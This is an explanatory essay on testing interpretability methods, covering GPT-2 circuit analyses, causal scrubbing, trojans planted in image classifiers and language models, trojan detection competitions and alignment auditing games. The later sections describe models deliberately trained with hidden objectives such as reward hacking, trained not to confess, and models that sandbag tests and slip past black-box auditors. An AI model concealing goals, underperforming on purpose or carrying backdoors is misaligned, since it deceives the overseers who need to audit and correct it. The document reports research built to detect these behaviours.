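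To find the heads, the researchers replaced the signal that one head sends to a later part of the model with the signal it sends when the model reads a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, that head mattered. They began with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards.

They then replaced the activity of all the heads outside the circuit with averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They themselves reported that the circuit did worse on harder tests. Knocking out all the name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over. When the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found large discrepancies.

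Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction, as Casper's standard requires. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is a real but modest success, since the researchers acknowledged that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

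### Charlie's roller skates

Casper objected that the algorithm does not cover indirect objects in general. His example was the prompt "Alice reminded Bob that it was Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wanted roller skates ...". The algorithm removes Bob and Charlie because both have been mentioned twice, so it outputs "Alice". When Casper tried the prompt on GPT-2 small, the model correctly answered "Charlie".

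Casper's example shows that GPT-2 small can do something the algorithm doesn't describe, either with other heads or by using the same heads in another way. It doesn't refute the circuit, which Wang and colleagues tested on sentences built from 15 templates, in which one name appears twice and the other once. Refuting it would require evidence that the 26 heads don't produce the model's answers on those sentences. The circuit explains how the model handles one narrow kind of sentence, and an engineer who took it as an account of indirect objects in English would make wrong predictions.

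Casper also complained that papers like this one did not explain their choice of task, but Wang and colleagues said they chose theirs because it was linguistically meaningful and an understandable algorithm could solve it. That partly answers the complaint, though it leaves unclear whether they had tried other tasks first. It also largely supports the charge that researchers choose toy tasks, since they picked this one partly because a person could write down the solution.

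### How far the circuit generalizes

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) later tested the circuit on sentences that the algorithm should get wrong, in which Mary's name also appeared two or three times. The full model's score, the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one, fell from 3.48 on ordinary sentences to 2.12 and 1.23. The isolated circuit scored 2.72 and 3.17, so it did better than the model it was supposed to explain.

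The cause was the way researchers isolate a circuit. On ordinary sentences, the heads that detect repeats need information only from the second "John", so the circuit includes no path to them from any other word. When "Mary" is repeated too, the full model detects both repeats and must choose between them. The isolated circuit can detect only the repeated "John", so it always suppresses that name, which is the wrong answer.

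Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for these sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. The new circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's preference. So the heads are used more widely than their discoverers had shown, and the three-step algorithm is too simple a description of what they do.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) examined two versions of the Mary and John sentence with a different method, sparse autoencoders. It found much the same heads as the original circuit, but also subtle differences depending on which name came first, which previous work had not distinguished.

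Explanations generalize less well when the wording changes more. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared ordinary sentences with variants that used the passive voice, added a third person, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". They used a program to find a separate circuit for each kind of sentence in GPT-2 small and two larger models, then tested whether the circuits were interchangeable. Of 21 pairs, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in one direction, and 4 in neither.

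These circuits were not the one found by hand, and GPT-2 small itself got only 61% of the three-person sentences right, so some of the failures may have occurred because the model can barely do the task. The failures also don't contradict the finding that heads get reused, because the same heads can be connected differently. On simple repeated sequences of words, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

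The most important result for an engineer is that the original circuit reproduces few of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the circuit gives the same answer as GPT-2 small on each sentence, including those the model gets wrong. When they replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages, as in the original study, the circuit agreed with about 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

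GPT-2 small makes few errors on this task, so a circuit can miss most of them and still score very well on average. But someone debugging a model wants to know about those errors, and a circuit that gives the right answer where the model fails can't explain the failure. The omitted heads caused many of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues restored a selection of heads at particular positions in the sentence, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. However, the larger circuit has 63 additions to understand.

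### Whether pruning can create a circuit

Casper raised a more basic worry, based on a study by Ramanujan and colleagues (2020). They took a network with random weights and, without adjusting the weights, removed the connections that did not help with a task. The remaining subnetwork performed the task well, so choosing which parts of a network to keep can be a way of training it. If a researcher cuts away whatever doesn't help a model with a task and the rest can still do it, the cutting may have created the ability, and the full model might work quite differently. Casper asked whether this could explain the indirect-object circuit.

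Accident probably can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' result. They found their heads by disturbing signals in the full model, rather than simply keeping whatever improved the score. They also tested heads individually, for example by calculating from the name movers' weights what these heads would output when they read a name. The name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A subnetwork that did the task by accident would be unlikely to contain parts that fit their proposed roles so well.

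The worry is still partly justified. The circuit that outperformed the full model on sentences with two Marys did so because other parts of the model had been cut away. Rai and colleagues found a related problem when they deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and tracking which object is in which box. Their program returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means it matches the full model. Yet the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

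### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research, where Wang's team also worked, proposed a stricter test. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observed in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that little work had been done to measure how well an interpretation explains a behavior. *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood's 2022 series of posts, is based on the idea that an explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a head carries only the position of a repeated name, its activation on one sentence should work equally well in any other sentence with the repeated name in the same position.

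The test turns this into a procedure:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of the quantities that the network supposedly computes, and match each quantity to a part of the network.
2. Take an input and work backwards from the output. For each part in the diagram, choose another input on which the explanation assigns that part the same value, and use the part's activation from there.
3. For the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use activations from inputs chosen at random.
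4. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the original performance survives. Redwood's usual measure runs from 0% for a random baseline to 100% for the untouched model.

Suppose someone claims that the heads that steer attention away from "John" carry only the position of his name. The test would replace these heads' activations with those from a sentence about Tom and Anna in which the repeated name has the same position. This would probably make the model somewhat worse at the task, because Wang and colleagues found that the heads also carry the name itself, although the position matters more. The drop in performance would show that the explanation was incomplete.

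Causal scrubbing addresses the pruning worry better than ordinary ablation does because it also disturbs the parts inside the circuit. To pass, a researcher has to specify what each part computes, not just find a subnetwork that performs the task, and a wrong specification will usually hurt performance.

However, vague explanations are less likely to fail the test. The claim that every detail of the network matters allows no swaps, so it passes perfectly but explains nothing. Researchers still have to judge whether an explanation is specific enough to be worth having. The result also applies only to the inputs they choose, so an explanation could pass on sentences like the one about Mary and John and still be wrong for sentences about Charlie. Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether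 parentheses balance. Casper had complained about simple tasks like these.

### Attribution graphs on a model in use

In March 2025 Anthropic published work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model its customers were using. The work appeared in two papers, which the software developer Simon Willison described in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. One introduced attribution graphs, which trace the intermediate steps between a particular prompt and the model's response. The other, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study a range of behaviors. For example, when the researchers gave the model the same prompt in three languages, it used similar circuits for each.

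The method builds on sparse autoencoders. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the model, with features that are easier to interpret, and draw a graph of how those features influence one another on a single prompt. They check the graph by suppressing or changing features in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.

This weakens the criticism that circuit researchers study only toy models. It also partly weakens the criticism that they study only toy tasks, because nobody had described in advance how a commercial language model handles the same question in different languages. But the prompts were short, and interpreting each graph still took people considerable effort.

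Anthropic's researchers were also unusually open about how they selected examples, reporting in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that the published examples were successes. Räuker and colleagues had asked for this kind of disclosure. The one-quarter figure is only a rough guide to how often the method works, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Each graph covers one prompt, so an engineer would need further tests to learn whether the explanation holds for other prompts.

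## Experiments with trojans planted in image classifiers

A planted trojan provides a known correct answer, which most re-tests of published explanations lacked. If researchers have trained a classifier to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", a tool that identifies a bowl as the trigger instead of the fork is wrong.

A trojan can also resemble a flaw that a test set misses, because the test photographs may not contain its trigger. To find it, an engineer has to work out how the network would handle pictures she doesn't have, which is the sort of prediction Casper's standard requires. Casper told Filan that trojans were also convenient because researchers can choose any trigger, and that finding one is much like finding a misleading cue that a network has learned from ordinary data.

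### Hubinger's auditing game

Before 2021, an interpretability team at OpenAI measured its progress by planting flaws in networks, an exercise it called the auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example to classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to work out what had changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

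Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a three-player version of the game for language models in *Automating Auditing* (2021). A judge specifies how a model should behave, and an attacker secretly alters a model so that it breaks the specification. An auditor inspects the altered model, without its training data or the original model for comparison, and describes what is wrong, and the judge scores the description. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains the model on false facts about capital cities, the auditor finds the errors among the model's stored associations, and the judge gives a high score. In another, the attacker trains the model on media from one side of politics, and the auditor gets a medium-low score for reporting only that the model talks about politics too much.

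Hubinger preferred to let the auditor run the model on any input, so that interpretability tools would have to improve on ordinary testing to be useful. He thought the auditing game tests whether people have missed anything about a model, whereas open-ended exploration only shows how well they can understand some things about it. He wanted to eventually train a language model to do the auditor's job.

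Researchers have since run audits of this kind on language models. The benchmark that Casper's group published in 2023 was simpler because it used image classifiers and nobody was trying to outwit the auditor.

### Twelve trojans in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used data poisoning (adding altered or mislabelled examples to the training data) and trained the network on the poisoned data for two more passes.

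Four of the trojans respond to a small patch. For one, the researchers pasted a smiley emoji at a random place in 1 of every 3,000 training pictures and changed the label to "bullfrog". They varied the patch's colors and blurred its edges so that the network would not simply learn to react to sharp edges. Another four trojans respond to a style, such as the texture of jellybeans or elephant skin. For these, the researchers used a program to redraw the same share of pictures in that style.

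The remaining four trojans respond to an object already in the photograph, so the researchers only had to change labels. For one of them, they used a second network to find training pictures that contained a fork, about 1 picture in 1,500, and relabelled them "cicada". These four trojans may be the most realistic of the twelve because, as the researchers point out, any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

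Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of picture. For example, a green star makes the network label a picture of a wallet as an orangutan. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also pasted the star onto other pictures without changing their labels.

In new pictures, the triggers for the patch and style trojans worked 82% to 100% of the time, but those for the object trojans worked only 31% to 43% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

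### Saliency methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on the patch trojans. They gave each method 100 pictures that already contained a patch and measured how closely its heatmap matched the patch's position. They repeated this on a second network, VGG-19, with the same trojans. Their baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the network.

Only one method, occlusion, beat the edge detector consistently. It covers one part of the picture after another and records how the output changes. Five other methods did somewhat better than the detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

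Giving the methods pictures that contained the trigger made the task much easier than real debugging. Filan called this a strange way to look for trojans, though he also found it embarrassing that the methods could not pick out a cartoon smiley face. Casper replied that an engineer who already had such pictures would probably do better to just study the pictures. He thought saliency methods might still be useful in court, such as to show whether a hiring system had relied on an applicant's race.

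The scoring was rather strict, however, because it compared each heatmap with the patch pixel by pixel. A heatmap with two bright spots on the smiley's eyes would score poorly, although it would show a person exactly where to look. No people looked at the heatmaps in this test. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues wrote that these results don't necessarily mean the methods are useless, only that the edge detector should not have been hard to beat.

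### Nine tools and a thousand people

The second test was closer to the real problem because it did not require any pictures with the trigger. It used feature-synthesis tools, which create a picture, or a patch to paste into one, that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones:

- Four versions of feature visualization. Two of them visualized the output neuron for the wrong answer, such as "cicada". The other two visualized ten neurons in the layer before it, chosen because boosting them raised the "cicada" output most. In each pair, one version built its pictures out of wave patterns and the other had a small network draw them.
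- TABOR, a method designed to recover the triggers of trojans.
- Adversarial patches, which start as noise and change pixel by pixel until they fool the network on many different pictures.
- Robust feature-level adversaries, which have the same aim but use an image generator. A program adjusts the generator's internal activations, and the resulting patches tend to look more like real things.
- A new variant of that method, which retrains the generator itself so that it can produce many different patches.
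- SNAFUE, also new, which makes synthetic patches of this kind and then searches about 265,000 real images for ones that the classifier represents similarly.

Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own measure. They recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine tools. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

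For the fork trojan, the options were car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. Of the people who saw patches from robust feature-level adversaries, 98% chose the fork. The figure was 90% for ordinary adversarial patches, 83% for the better visualization of the "cicada" neuron, and 71% for SNAFUE's real images. With the new variant that retrains the generator, only 1% chose the fork, which is far below chance. The images must have looked more like one of the wrong answers, and they would have misled an engineer who relied on them. However, everyone identified the sandwich trojan with the same variant.

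The table below shows the results for all 12 trojans.

| Trigger | Pictures affected | Wrong answer | How often the trojan works | People correct with the best single tool | People correct with all nine tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | any | bullfrog | 95.8% | 97% | 70% |
| Clownfish (patch) | any | albatross | 93.3% | 93% | 73% |
| Green star (patch) | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% | 73% | 55% |
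| Strawberry (patch) | red wolves | goose | 92.0% | 69% | 35% |
| Jaguar (style) | any | vizsla, a dog breed | 98.1% | 35% | 12% |
| Elephant skin (style) | any | ice cream | 100% | 43% | 4% |
| Jellybeans (style) | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% | 45% | 7% |
| Wood grain (style) | ladles | capuchin monkey | 82.0% | 26% | 7% |
| Fork (object) | any | cicada | 30.8% | 98% | 88% |
| Apple (object) | any | bucket | 38.7% | 97% | 94% |
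| Sandwich (object) | any | cellphone | 37.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Donut (object) | any | spoonbill | 42.8% | 86% | 45% |

The column for the best single tool overstates how useful the tools are, because the best tool changes from row to row and an engineer would not know in advance which one to trust. Averaged over all 12 trojans, people got less than 50% right with every tool. They did best with robust feature-level adversaries, at 47%, followed by the two new tools at 42% and 39%. The best version of feature visualization scored 37%, TABOR scored 18%, and both wave-pattern versions of feature visualization scored 12%, no better than guessing. People who saw the images from all nine tools got 49% right, which was not significantly better than the best tool alone.

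The style trojans account for much of these poor results. Without them, robust feature-level adversaries would have averaged 65%, and on the four object trojans they averaged 80%. Casper and colleagues judged that no tool had succeeded on the style trojans. They doubted even TABOR's 45% for jellybeans, because TABOR's images looked like random noise, which may look more like jellybeans than like the other options.

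The three best tools all came from research on adversarial attacks, which aims to fool networks rather than explain them. Casper helped to develop all three tools as well as the test, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. However, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that another team set a new record on the benchmark and that style trojans were again hard to identify.

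### How hard the test was

The participants had an easier job than a real engineer would. The researchers ran every tool on the wrong class that the trojan made the network predict, such as "cicada". An engineer would have 1,000 classes to check, might not know that there was anything to find, and would not have a list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real bugs may be much harder to find. They also warn that the results could depend on details of the survey and on the choice of just 12 trojans, and that it is unclear how much failing the benchmark counts against a tool.

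The worry about strong associations is reasonable, but the benchmark doesn't show that stronger trojans are easier to find. The object trojans were by far the weakest, and people found them most often. The elephant-skin trojan worked every time, but no more than 43% of people identified it with any one tool. The comparison is imperfect because the answer options were words for the object trojans and images for the others, which may have made the object trojan questions easier.

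Filan also objected that feature synthesis may be the wrong kind of tool for finding trojans. If a small share of the training pictures labelled "dog" showed his own grinning face, a program searching for the best way to get the answer "dog" should still produce a dog, not his face. Casper liked the point and said that these searches are not exhaustive. He added that a tool produces more recognizable images if it starts from a generator trained on ordinary photographs, but may then be less able to produce a strange trigger. SNAFUE avoids part of Filan's problem by discarding images that the classifier already associates with the target class.

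The study also doesn't compare the tools with the simplest alternative, looking at the training data, which is what Bob does in Casper's parable. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so the researchers must have relabelled roughly 850 of them as "cicada", and no class has more than 1,300 real pictures. Anyone who opened the cicada folder would have noticed the forks. The omission makes sense if the person searching has no access to the training data, like Hubinger's auditor or a company that downloads someone else's model. But an engineer who trained the network herself would probably not need any of the nine tools to find these trojans.

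The same paper gives some evidence about flaws that nobody planted. The researchers used SNAFUE to search for real images that would change the answer of a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, when pasted into a photograph. Pasting in a cat could change the answer from envelope to carton, and pasting in a young child could change it from tandem bicycle to tricycle, probably because cats tend to appear with cartons, and young children with tricycles, in the training photographs. Without human help, SNAFUE also found working patches for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. For each of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, they picked the most effective patch, and 963 of these patches fooled the classifier at least half the time.

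SNAFUE did much worse on unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs and traffic lights, to study how a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian. Only 1 patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the pictures. So the tool can find real flaws, but it was least reliable in the example most clearly relevant to safety.

### What the benchmark says about mechanistic work

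None of the nine tools traces a circuit, and Casper told Filan that the benchmark did not cover reverse engineering or model editing. The benchmark therefore can't show whether mechanistic interpretability would help find trojans.

In the most relevant result, visualizing the output neuron with the better drawing method led to 37% correct answers, while visualizing ten neurons inside the network led to only 24%. Casper and colleagues think this is likely because networks recognize a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so pictures of individual neurons mostly show irrelevant features. Researchers who study circuits could readily accept this explanation, since they already knew that many neurons are polysemantic. The result counts against looking for bugs one neuron at a time, but the study did not test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to solve this problem.

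Casper told Filan that searching through possible inputs may never find the best-hidden failures, and that this might give mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training a unique advantage. He did not treat the benchmark as evidence against mechanistic work.

### Misleading backgrounds and hospital tags

A classifier that labels a fork "cicada" has an unusual bug. Julius Adebayo, who had led the tests on scrambled networks, also planted more ordinary flaws and checked whether people noticed them.

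In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to rely on the backgrounds, and could sort pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. Saliency methods revealed this reliance because their heatmaps highlighted the background. They were little help in detecting wrong training labels, another common flaw. When the researchers swapped 10% of the labels, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as one from a network trained with the correct label.

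The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Sound models got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on which saliency method produced the heatmaps. Models that relied on the background got 2 or 3, and some testers still recommended them. The testers firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers caution that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about.

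In that experiment, some people did not act on the heatmaps even though they contained the right information. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which the person does not know what to look for. In one experiment they trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures from other classes and checked that this changed the network's answer more than 85% of the time.

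When an X-ray included the tag, the heatmaps usually marked it. But they also tended to mark the tag for networks that didn't rely on it, which could lead an engineer to try to fix a fault that wasn't there. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag might look only at X-rays without it. On those X-rays, three of the four saliency methods produced heatmaps for the faulty network that only weakly resembled those for a sound one. But an engineer would have no sound network to compare them with, and nothing in the heatmaps would point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), written partly in response, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this problem. It is more hopeful, and its subtitle states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

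Adebayo's group also ran a larger study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw only a dog-breed classifier's predictions. Others also saw heatmaps, a list of the most influential training pictures, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user supplies. Among people not warned about misleading cues, faulty models got a median rating of 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of the three methods. The differences were statistically significant, but the explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty models without leading them to clearly reject them.

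Warning people about the possible cues made little difference to those with heatmaps or training pictures, who still gave the faulty models a 3. Only the people with TCAV rejected the models, giving them a median rating of 2. TCAV can test only the concepts the user supplies, so it is better suited to confirming a suspected flaw than to discovering an unsuspected one.

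## Trojan competitions and blind audits

Casper's group knew every trigger when it tested interpretability tools on planted trojans, and it had helped develop three of the tools. In a competition, organizers hide the flaws and outsiders look for them, so the outsiders have to choose their methods and examples without knowing the answers.

Competitions have a different weakness, because entrants choose their own methods, usually the ones they expect to score best in the time available. If no entrant uses circuit tracing, the results don't show that it would have failed, although they do suggest that entrants didn't expect it to win.

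### Finding trojans from statistics of the weights

In the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, participants had to identify which neural networks had trojans. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 3,000 image classifiers for the main track, half of them with trojans (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). The networks recognized handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. Each trigger was either a patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended into the whole picture. Participants received 1,000 of the networks, each labeled as having a trojan or not, and built detectors to judge networks they had not seen.

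Each detector gave every network a suspicion score. The organizers measured how likely a random trojaned network was to score higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Three published detectors served as baselines and scored between 62.9% and 73.7%. The winning team, Exness, scored 99.98%.

Two other tracks used only networks with trojans. In one, participants had to name the wrong answer that the trojan produced. The winners were right for 98.6% of the networks, compared with 55.7% for the best baseline. In the other, participants had to mark where in the picture the trigger patch went. Their score was the area where the predicted and true patches overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered. The winners scored only 28.4%, though the best baseline scored 6.6%. In a final round, teams faced trojans that another participant had designed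 to escape known detectors, and the two best entries still separated trojaned from clean networks perfectly.

Exness calculated summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained a simple model on them to detect whether a network had a trojan. One of the two teams with a perfect score in the final round trained a larger classifier directly on the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) later applied a linear classifier to the weights of the challenge's networks.

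The team that won the other two tracks relied partly on trigger search. For each possible wrong answer, a program adjusts a candidate trigger until the model outputs that answer for pictures containing the trigger. TABOR, one of the tools in Casper's benchmark, works this way.

None of these methods explained how a trojaned network worked. The weight classifiers examine the inside of a network but report only whether it has a trojan, so they don't count as interpretability under Räuker and colleagues' definition. Yet someone deciding whether to use a downloaded model may need only a reliable yes or no. The result therefore supports the critics' point that understanding a network is not always the best way to find out what is wrong with it.

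However, the person with the downloaded model might not be able to match these near-perfect scores. The winning detectors were trained on 1,000 labelled networks that the organizers had made in the same way as the test networks, and she would have no comparable training set. TrojAI, a US government program on trojan detection, also settled on weight analysis and trigger search. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the program's detectors easily overfitted to their training networks, sometimes even to the characteristics of one round of testing.

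The choice of triggers also gave interpretability tools little opportunity to help. A person who sees a picture of a fork can guess that forks are the trigger, but would learn nothing from a picture of random pixels.

### A thousand triggers in a language model

In 2023 the organizers asked for something closer to an explanation. They planted 1,000 trojans in Pythia, a language model, and participants had to recover the triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" makes the model output a command that tampers with a computer's operating system. Each of the 100 planted outputs had ten triggers. Participants received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and a copy of the original model, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

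According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the final score was the average of two measures, each ranging from 0 to 1. The first, recall, was how closely the submitted triggers resembled the real ones in their words and phrases. The second was how closely the model's output matched the planted output when it received a submitted trigger.

| Method | Success in producing the planted output | Resemblance to the real triggers |
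|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Baseline GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| Baseline PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Baseline UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |

The winners could make the model produce nearly every planted output, but they had not found the real triggers. Maloyan and colleagues estimated that random sentences similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance to the real ones, because some words match by chance. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, reported that no competitor scored above 0.17.

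The winners used a program that searched for inputs. It started with some text, used the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words would make the planted output more likely, tried a sample of them, kept the best one and repeated. The program needs access to the weights, but it doesn't show how the model works. Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which don't need the weights, could find text that produced the planted outputs.

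The search missed the real triggers because many other strings produced the same outputs by accident. When Straznickas and colleagues started the search from the real triggers, it moved away from them in about two-thirds of cases because it found different text that made the planted output more likely.

Interpretability might have helped here, since the participants needed to know what the organizers had changed in the model. Straznickas and colleagues tried to work this out mechanistically but failed because of a side effect of the organizers' training. Their one clue was that a search often finished much sooner, sometimes within one to three steps, when they started it from a known trigger for an unrelated output. They suspected that the trojans had become connected inside the model, and said they would start there if they continued. They thought mechanistic tools might make progress on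 the problem.

They also pointed out that a real defender would be worse off than the participants, because she would not have a list of the bad outputs, examples of the triggers or the original model. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), another participant questioned whether existing methods of recovering triggers could support reliable audits.

The challenge shows that input search is very good at making a model misbehave in a known way. It provides much less evidence about mechanistic interpretability, because few teams could have tried it. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports at most 26 teams for this task and 18 for the detection task in 2022.

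### Spoon, carrot, chair and potted plant

Casper's group also opened its own benchmark to outsiders in a competition that ended in March 2024. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known trojans, and the organizers tested these on 100 people in the same way as before. The prize for beating the earlier record of 49% was $4,000.

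A team led by Jieun Yun set the new record by improving the tool that retrains an image generator. The new version accounted for differences between the trojaned network's predictions and those of a clean network.

The other challenge gave entrants no list of options, which made it harder in one way. Casper's group had secretly planted four more trojans with everyday objects as triggers. Entrants knew which wrong answer each trojan produced, could use any means to find its trigger, and had one guess per trojan. The triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time. The table shows each entry's guesses, with the correct ones in bold.

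| Entry | Spoon, which gives "lawn mower" | Carrot, which gives "drum" | Chair, which gives "coho salmon" | Potted plant, which gives "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | **wooden spoon** | **carrot** | **chair** | **flowerpot** |
| Nicolson | **spoon** | **carrot** | **chair** | **potted plant** |
| Moore and others | **spoon** | basket | **chair** | **potted plant** |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | **spoon** | **carrot** | **chair** | Christmas tree |
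| Nguyen | **spoon** | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

Angus Nicolson's entry is a clear success for a method that reads a network's internal activations. It builds on TCAV, which did best in Adebayo's largest study but could test only concepts the user supplied. Nicolson had a language model generate a long list of words, then used CLIP, a model that relates words to pictures, to turn each word into a direction in the network's activations. He measured how strongly each direction affected an answer such as "drum", and ranked the words by how much more they affected the trojaned network than an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

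The wrong guesses illustrate Filan's objection that feature synthesis tends to find ordinary associations. Nguyen used SNAFUE, one of Casper's tools, and guessed "barrel" for the drum trojan and "boxing gloves" for the punching bag trojan. Even a classifier without a trojan might confuse either pair. Tagade and Rumbelow had the same problem. When they generated images to maximize a class's score, ordinary features of the class tended to hide the trojan.

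Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which probably helped them discard ordinary associations. Someone with a suspicious model from the internet may not have a clean version to compare it with.

Casper and colleagues concluded that several methods could now help people find every type of trojan except style trojans. They considered this encouraging evidence that interpretability tools for image models might be a practical and competitive way to find combinations of ordinary objects that make a model fail.

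### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game on a language model, much as Hubinger had proposed. Its researchers trained the model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The objective involved reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it.

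The result is impressive, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. People also vary in skill, and nobody can repeat an audit without already knowing the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to do the audits instead, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

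A single agent won the game 13% of the time. It often lost because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They reported that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning.

That is some of the better evidence that interpretability can help audit a language model. It doesn't show how much the tools would help an engineer who can already search the training data. The researchers also tested the agent on the same game they had used to develop it, so its success rate may be unrepresentative.

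But questioning a model is not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could use only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

To compare tools on more than one hidden objective, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

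An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were black-box, meaning they work only with a model's inputs and outputs. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. The success rate was 58.0% when the investigated model continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote a user's next message, and 51.6% when it continued an answer whose opening words were supplied.

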